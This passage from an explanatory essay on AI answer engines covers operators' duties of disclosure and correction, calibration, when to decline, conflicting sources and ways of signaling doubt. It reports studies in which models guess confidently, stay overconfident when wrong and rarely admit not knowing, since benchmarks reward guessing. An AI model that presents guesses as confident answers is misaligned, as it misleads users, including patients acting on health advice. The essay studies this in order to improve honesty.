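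This objection refines the duty more than it weakens it. On diet and pancreatic cancer, an honest answer would name the organizations that disagree and explain that the right advice may depend on whether the patient is losing weight. On whether vaccines are a hoax, it would state the evidence plainly and might mention that some websites claim otherwise. An answer engine can't make this judgment by counting pages, because ten sites may have copied the same mistake.

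Commercial influence is the clearest case for a duty of disclosure. Grimmelmann argued that proper disclosure can defuse almost any deception. This is more plausible for a list of links, where a reader can skip an entry labeled as an ad, than for a written answer. If a mower company pays to have its product described as "reliable", a label at the bottom of the paragraph doesn't show which word the company bought. Operators should therefore not let payment influence the answer's claims, and they should label the ads around it. They should also disclose in the answer when a cited review earns its author a commission.

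Disclosures should probably concentrate on payments connected to a particular answer. If every free engine depends on advertising, full disclosure would put a warning on everything, and readers might soon ignore it. General facts about how the company makes money can go on a separate page, which would also make it easier to meet Shah and Bender's request for openness about the economic forces behind search.

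The last duty is to correct errors. A newspaper can print a correction for roughly the same readers who saw the mistake, but an answer engine generates a new answer each time, and the one a reader saw may never appear again. The operator could notify people who had seen a dangerous answer while signed in, but it would have to keep and search records of what they asked about their health. Grimmelmann's duty of loyalty includes protecting that kind of information. For most mistakes, it would be better to fix the cause, test differently worded questions to see whether the error returns, and publish a log of serious errors.

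An apology in the chat is no substitute for a correction. *Chatbot apologies* argues that even if chatbots could make assertions, they might still lack the agency and social standing needed to apologize. A model can also apologize fluently to one user and repeat the mistake to the next. The operator, however, can commit to a correction and carry it out.

### Operators, sources and users

*Justified Belief in a Digital Age* (Miller and Record, 2013) argues that a belief is justified only if the person formed it responsibly, which means users owe as much checking as is practicable. If you phone a colleague to ask whether a letter has arrived, the colleague should look through the mail before answering, but you wouldn't blame them for missing a letter that had slipped behind a desk. New technology can raise the standard. Once photo-finish cameras were available, judges of close races could no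 longer rely on their eyes alone.

Miller and Record wrote about personalized search, which filters results by methods that companies keep secret. They distinguish users who could have made a relevant check but didn't from users who couldn't. Both situations arise with answer engines. Someone who takes a medicine without opening the link beside the dose has skipped a check they could have made. But when an engine never searches for local herbicide rules, the user can't inspect the searches it did run unless the product shows them.

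The design of an answer engine's citations strongly affects how much checking its operator can fairly expect of users. Checking a claim takes a few seconds if the link opens at the sentence that supports it, but could take half an hour if the link opens at the start of a 40-page report. An operator that chooses the second design has a weak case for blaming users who didn't check.

Miller and Record conclude that users can usually make up for what they don't know about a filter by consulting other sources, and that they should do so when it is easy. But Tanya de Villiers-Botha, in *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation*, points out that people who follow advice to fact-check will very likely use Google Search to do it. A reader who doubts one AI Overview may therefore check it against another.

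Sources have duties too. A gardening magazine should date its articles, state which climate its advice is for, and correct its misprints. But it can't control what an engine does with a careful article, and some writers never meant to inform anyone. The *Onion* published its article about eating rocks for readers who could see that it was a joke.

The table applies these considerations to four mistakes. The magazine and the product ranking are invented examples.

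| Mistake | Source | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engine presents satire about eating rocks as advice. | Little responsibility. The original readers could recognize the joke. | Most of it. The system removed the signs that it was a joke. | Some. The advice is absurd enough to prompt a check. |
| An engine gives liver test ranges for men without saying so. | None, if the page stated the condition. | Nearly all of it. | Little. Nothing in the answer looks wrong. |
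| A magazine misprints six weeks as six days, and an engine repeats it. | Most of it, along with a duty to publish a correction. | Some, especially if other retrieved pages gave six weeks. | Some. The herbicide's label is easy to check. |
| A company publishes a fake ranking that puts its own product first, and an engine repeats it. | Full responsibility for the deception. | A duty to guard against a well-known tactic and to name the company. | Some, before an expensive purchase. |

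When an answer engine repeats a company's fake ranking that it should have caught, the company is responsible for the deception and the engine's operator for its carelessness, and neither one's fault reduces the other's.

Placing so much responsibility on operators risks encouraging people to believe any answer an engine gives. But making answers less trustworthy would be a poor way to teach caution, and it would do the most harm to people who can't check them. A user's responsibility also grows when other people depend on the result. A nurse who copies liver test ranges from an AI Overview into a leaflet owes patients a check that someone who is just curious could reasonably skip.

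## When should an answer engine express doubt or decline to answer?

An answer engine that asserts only what its evidence supports still has to decide what to write when the evidence falls short. The most helpful wording depends on the source of the doubt. The table illustrates this with invented answers to the question of how long to wait after applying a herbicide before sowing grass.

| Reason for doubt | Wording that would help | What the reader can do |
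|---|---|---|
| The engine may have misread a page. | "The label lists separate waiting times for grass and vegetables, and six weeks may be the one for vegetables." | Open the label and look. |
| The sources disagree. | "The manufacturer recommends six weeks. A university advice service recommends eight in cold soil." | Work out which advice fits their garden. |
| The evidence is thin. | "The only waiting time we found for this product is in a 2009 forum post." | Ask the manufacturer, or wait longer to be safe. |

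"Results may vary" would be true but useless in all three cases. Opening the label takes a minute and settles whether it was misread, but rereading the forum post adds no new information.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. An engine that marks 100 claims as 90% certain is well calibrated at that level if 90 of them are true, and overconfident if only 70 are.

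A calibrated engine can still be unhelpful. In Oumi's February 2026 test, 91% of AI Overviews answered the trivia question correctly. An engine with that record could label every answer "91% certain" and be perfectly calibrated on those questions, but readers couldn't tell from the label which nine answers in 100 were wrong. To be useful, an engine also has to give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

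*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, which squares the gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.36 at 60% confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models beat the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated random guesser. A company's announcement of a more accurate model therefore does not show that the model's confidence is more reliable.

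### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a correct answer is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one does harm *c*, and declining is worth nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*), which *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) calls the Chow threshold. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the engine should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 80% if the harm is four times the benefit, and to 95% if it is 19 times.

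An average accuracy of 91% doesn't show that an engine meets any of these thresholds on a particular question. The engine could be 97% accurate on the easier 80% of questions but only 67% accurate on the harder 20%.

| Harm from a wrong answer | Threshold | Value of answering all 100 | Value of answering only the easier 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = *b* | 50% | 82*b* | 75*b* |
| *c* = 4*b* | 80% | 55*b* | 68*b* |
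| *c* = 19*b* | 95% | −80*b* | 32*b* |

If the questions are about film release dates, the engine should answer all of them. When an error does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, it should decline the 20 harder questions, even though its overall accuracy is well above 80%. In the last row, answering everything does more harm than good (91*b* − 9 × 19*b*), but the easier questions are still worth answering. If the engine uses the same tone for all 100 answers, the reader can't tell which group is 97% accurate and which is 67% accurate.

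When an answer engine declines to answer a search, the user usually still has the ranked links, which are worth something. If a correct answer is worth *b*, a wrong one does harm *c*, and the links alone are worth *v*, the engine should answer only when its probability of being right is above (*c* + *v*)/(*b* + *c*). With *c* = 4*b* and links worth half as much as a correct answer, that threshold is 90%, compared with 80% if the links were worth nothing.

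The engine also has to estimate *c* without knowing who is asking. A student revising for an exam and a patient holding a test result might ask the same question about liver enzymes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. An engine could set stricter thresholds for some topics, or show its confidence and let readers apply their own thresholds, though this works only if the confidence is calibrated.

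An engine whose confidence falls below the threshold can also make a less specific claim. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that isn't sure of someone's birthday. It may be safe for the model to answer "sometime in autumn" when "September 30" is too uncertain.

### Why systems guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the formula above, that makes both *c* and the threshold zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by guessing every time. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a passable answer containing invented facts.

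The incentive matters because developers use these scores to choose between models. On SimpleQA, the trivia benchmark that Oumi used, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined and made far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of nine raises it to 90%. The 2026 paper tested equivalent rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but Kalai and colleagues found that with the two higher penalties, all four would have scored better by never answering.

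Telling a model the penalty for an error is therefore not enough to make it suitably cautious. It helped to have the model answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring, which gives developers a reason not to use the method. The experiment shows that the tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's products results from that reward.

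Models also learn to sound sure because people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Companies have a commercial reason to avoid blank responses, since a user who gets no answer may try a competitor. In the Tow Center's test, seven of the eight tools rarely declined to answer.

### Does searching the web help?

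Search gives a model more facts, but some questions can't be answered. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, however good search becomes. When a search fails, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about the future, some contained a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some left out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But with search, the models correctly abstained on only 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 54.7% without it.

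One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of that fall. The average for the other eight fell from about 52.7% to 50.2%, so for most models search greatly improved accuracy and made them only slightly less likely to decline to answer. The more serious problem is that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions with or without search.

The retrieved pages help explain why. The six models in this part of the study held back only 16% to 20% of the time when every page seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when every page indicated that the question had no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the pages retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. People mostly publish what they know, so few gardening sites have a page noting that nobody has tested a certain herbicide on a certain grass.

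Showing the models examples of when to decline raised correct abstentions from 50.2% to 63.4% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%. If both kinds of success count equally, the examples improve overall results once more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable. Xie and colleagues took their questions from existing benchmarks, so the study doesn't show what share of real searches is unanswerable. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that instructing small models to decline doesn't work reliably when the retrieved text is misleading.

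Search can also make a model more confident when it is wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model answering from memory with a version trained to search. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 15.5% to 43.1% with search, but on questions both versions got wrong, average stated confidence also rose, from 0.88 to 0.95. On math problems, by contrast, tools for running code lowered confidence in wrong answers from 0.97 to 0.89. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code gives definite feedback, whereas search returns noisy text that can look like confirmation. The problem seems at least partly fixable, since rewarding calibration during training reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by up to 68%, with little loss of accuracy.

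Installing a stronger model probably won't, by itself, make an answer engine better at declining when it should. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes a test that pairs tasks an AI agent should carry out with similar ones it should refuse. The best of 17 frontier models scored 59.5%, and a model's skill at the tasks was largely unrelated to its skill at declining. The paper's own experiments used questions that nobody could yet answer, such as short-term price movements. Some models always committed to a prediction and others never did, with no clear relation to their general ability. Neither the test nor the experiments involved ordinary search questions, so they are only indirect evidence about answer engines.

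### When the sources disagree

Two pages can differ without contradicting each other. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts a conflict as substantive if sources contradict each other on a core fact, give significantly different numbers or dates, or reach clearly opposing conclusions. Extra detail and different phrasing don't count. By this test, "April 1912" and "10 April 1912" agree on when the *Titanic* sailed, and reporting a dispute would only confuse people.

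Real conflicts also need different treatment depending on their cause. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, a Google Research project, had experts classify the search results for 458 queries:

- In 115 cases the pages gave different but compatible answers. Whether a bus is faster than driving depends on the city, so an engine should combine the answers and not present a debate.
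- In another 115, opinions or research findings conflicted. The engine should describe each side neutrally.
- In 62, some pages were out of date. The engine should prefer the newer information, and can mention that older figures exist.
- In 5, a page was probably wrong, and the engine should disregard it.

The other 161 had no conflict. The researchers chose queries likely to produce disagreement, so these counts don't show how common each type is in everyday searches.

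An engine that mistakes one type of conflict between sources for another can mislead people without misquoting anyone. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a search that retrieves a 2010 guideline recommending 400 units of vitamin D and a 2020 one recommending 600 to 800. Presenting these as rival opinions would wrongly suggest that the 2010 advice is still current. The opposite mistake, treating an ongoing research dispute as a difference between old and new advice, would hide the dispute. Cattan and colleagues found that models often responded inappropriately to the type of conflict, and that they did much better when asked to reason about the conflict before answering.

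Models also can't reliably judge which side of a conflict to believe. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave them conflicting evidence from text documents and structured databases, and they could not consistently tell which to trust. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models consistently favored some types of source over others, but repeating a claim in low-credibility sources could reverse the preference. An engine that chooses one side without disclosing the conflict might therefore repeat a blogger's mistake because two other sites copied it. Naming the sources on each side would at least give readers a chance to notice the mistake.

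### Ways of signaling doubt

| Signal | What it tells the reader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer on every page | AI makes mistakes in general. | It is the same for right and wrong answers. |
| Hedged wording, such as "may" or "I think" | This statement could be less certain. | Models hedge inconsistently and seldom give the reason. |
| A confidence mark on a single claim | Which claim to check first | It misleads if the confidence is badly calibrated. |
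| Sources side by side | Who disagrees, and about what | It takes space and can make a fringe view look equal. |
| Links only | The engine isn't offering an answer. | The reader does the work and may not know why. |

In Li and Aral's experiment, an explanation of AI search that mentioned the technology's drawbacks had no clear effect on trust. This is the closest test of a general disclaimer, but it is weak evidence because the same text assured readers that high-quality web results reduce the problem.

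Hedged wording may fail to warn users about most of a model's errors. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five downloadable models on 142 factual questions without web search. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but a reader who rejected every hedged answer would still have accepted 75.3% of the wrong ones. The study did not count words such as "likely" and "generally" as hedges, so a stricter reader might have noticed a few more warnings.

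Each question also appeared in a version missing a key detail, such as the chief's name in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Otherwise they mostly guessed, and only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail. Sadi and colleagues found that wrong answers to these incomplete questions were hedged only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones, and the difference could be due to chance. An answer engine would do better to ask "Which chief do you mean?" than to give a hedged answer.

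Marks on individual claims can direct readers' attention to the ones that need it. In Li and Aral's experiment, colored marks lowered trust, but they should lower it more for false claims than for true ones, and an average trust score can't show whether they did.

An engine that hedges every answer doesn't help readers choose which ones to check. If the engine that gets 91 of 100 questions right hedges all its answers, a reader who checks them all makes about 11 checks for each error found. People would probably learn to ignore the hedges. If the engine hedges only the 20 harder questions, the reader finds an error about every three checks and still catches most of the mistakes. An engine that sounds sure of everything, as one did on most of *DeepTRACE*'s debate questions, also leaves readers unable to choose what to check.

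An answer engine can also decline too often. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) compared training methods on 158 questions about made-up things and 88 that had answers. The method that declined the made-up questions most often did so by lowering the model's confidence on all questions, and its accuracy and calibration on the answerable ones fell sharply. A search product like that would send people back to the links for answers it could have given correctly.

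### Answers withheld without explanation

Showing only links can be a good way to decline, if users can tell why the answer is missing. Xu and colleagues programmed their crawler to recognize two messages that Google sometimes displays, one that an AI Overview is not available for the search and the other that Google can't generate one right now, but neither message gives a reason.

Google appears to have restricted generated answers on at least one health topic, Covid, without announcing it. In 2024, Li and Aral got generated answers for 51% of health queries but only 1% of queries that mentioned Covid. Phrasing is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Queries written as statements trigger fewer answers than questions do, but even they got one 16% of the time. Google may have changed this since. The evidence for a restriction on politics is weaker because it comes from short trending queries.

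It is also unclear whether answer engines withhold answers because the evidence is weak. Across 19 topics, Xu and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often AI Overviews appeared and how well the cited pages supported them (a correlation of 0.31, which could be chance). Politics had one of the lowest rates of AI Overviews and the second-highest rate of supported claims, 93.7%. Google might have withheld political answers that were poorly supported, or it might have wanted to avoid controversy.

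Companies have reasons to keep some of these rules private. Spammers could exploit exact thresholds, and a notice on every page of links would be clutter. But a company can list the topics it avoids without revealing how it scores confidence. Someone who sees no summary for a question about vaccine safety might conclude that the evidence is uncertain when the company is only being cautious. An engine should therefore say whether it is following a company policy ("We don't generate answers on this topic") or couldn't find a good source ("We found no reliable page").

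### One health question, three answers

One of Cattan and colleagues' queries is whether fasting is beneficial for people with diabetes, and they show three passages retrieved for it. The first reports that in a few small human studies, intermittent fasting led to weight loss and reduced the need for insulin. The second advises people with diabetes against it, and the third describes it as an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. The three answers below are invented, but an engine could write any of them from those passages.

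A flat answer:

> Yes. Intermittent fasting is an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. It helps people lose weight and reduces their need for insulin.

A vaguely hedged answer:

> Intermittent fasting may benefit some people with diabetes, but research is ongoing and individual results can vary. Consult a healthcare professional before changing your diet.

An answer that is specific about the doubt:

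> Sources disagree about intermittent fasting for people with diabetes. In a few small studies, patients who fasted lost weight and needed less insulin, and one source calls fasting an effective treatment for type 2. Another advises against it for anyone with diabetes. Small studies can't show how safe fasting is for most patients. If you take insulin, your usual dose could be too high while you fast, so it's safest to ask your doctor before you start.

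In a real product, the last answer would also name and link each source.

| Reader | Flat | Vaguely hedged | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who takes insulin | Might start fasting on their usual dose. | Is told to see a professional, but not why it matters. | Knows that the dose is the danger and what to ask. |
| Someone with type 2 diabetes who takes no medicine | Might expect a proven treatment. | Can't tell whether fasting is promising. | Knows the results are encouraging but come from small studies. |
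| Someone who wants to check | Can open the page that agrees and stop there. | Has no particular claim to check. | Can look for larger studies and for the reason behind the warning. |

The flat answer would probably pass a citation audit, because the passages support each of its sentences. But it leaves out the disagreement and the size of the studies, which the insulin user needs to know. The vague answer is hard to fault, but almost the same words would fit any diet and any illness, so it protects the company better than it informs the patient.

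The specific answer replaces a doubtful "yes" with narrower claims that the engine can make with more confidence. An engine might not be confident enough to recommend fasting to an insulin user, but it can be very confident that the studies were small and that one source advises against the diet. It infers the warning about the dose from the finding that fasting reduces the need for insulin, and a reader can follow that reasoning.

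This answer is more than three times as long as the flat one, and many people won't finish it. The engine could put the warning about insulin first, so that someone who reads only one sentence sees the one most likely to prevent harm. A flat answer would be right for a question about the date the *Titanic* sailed.
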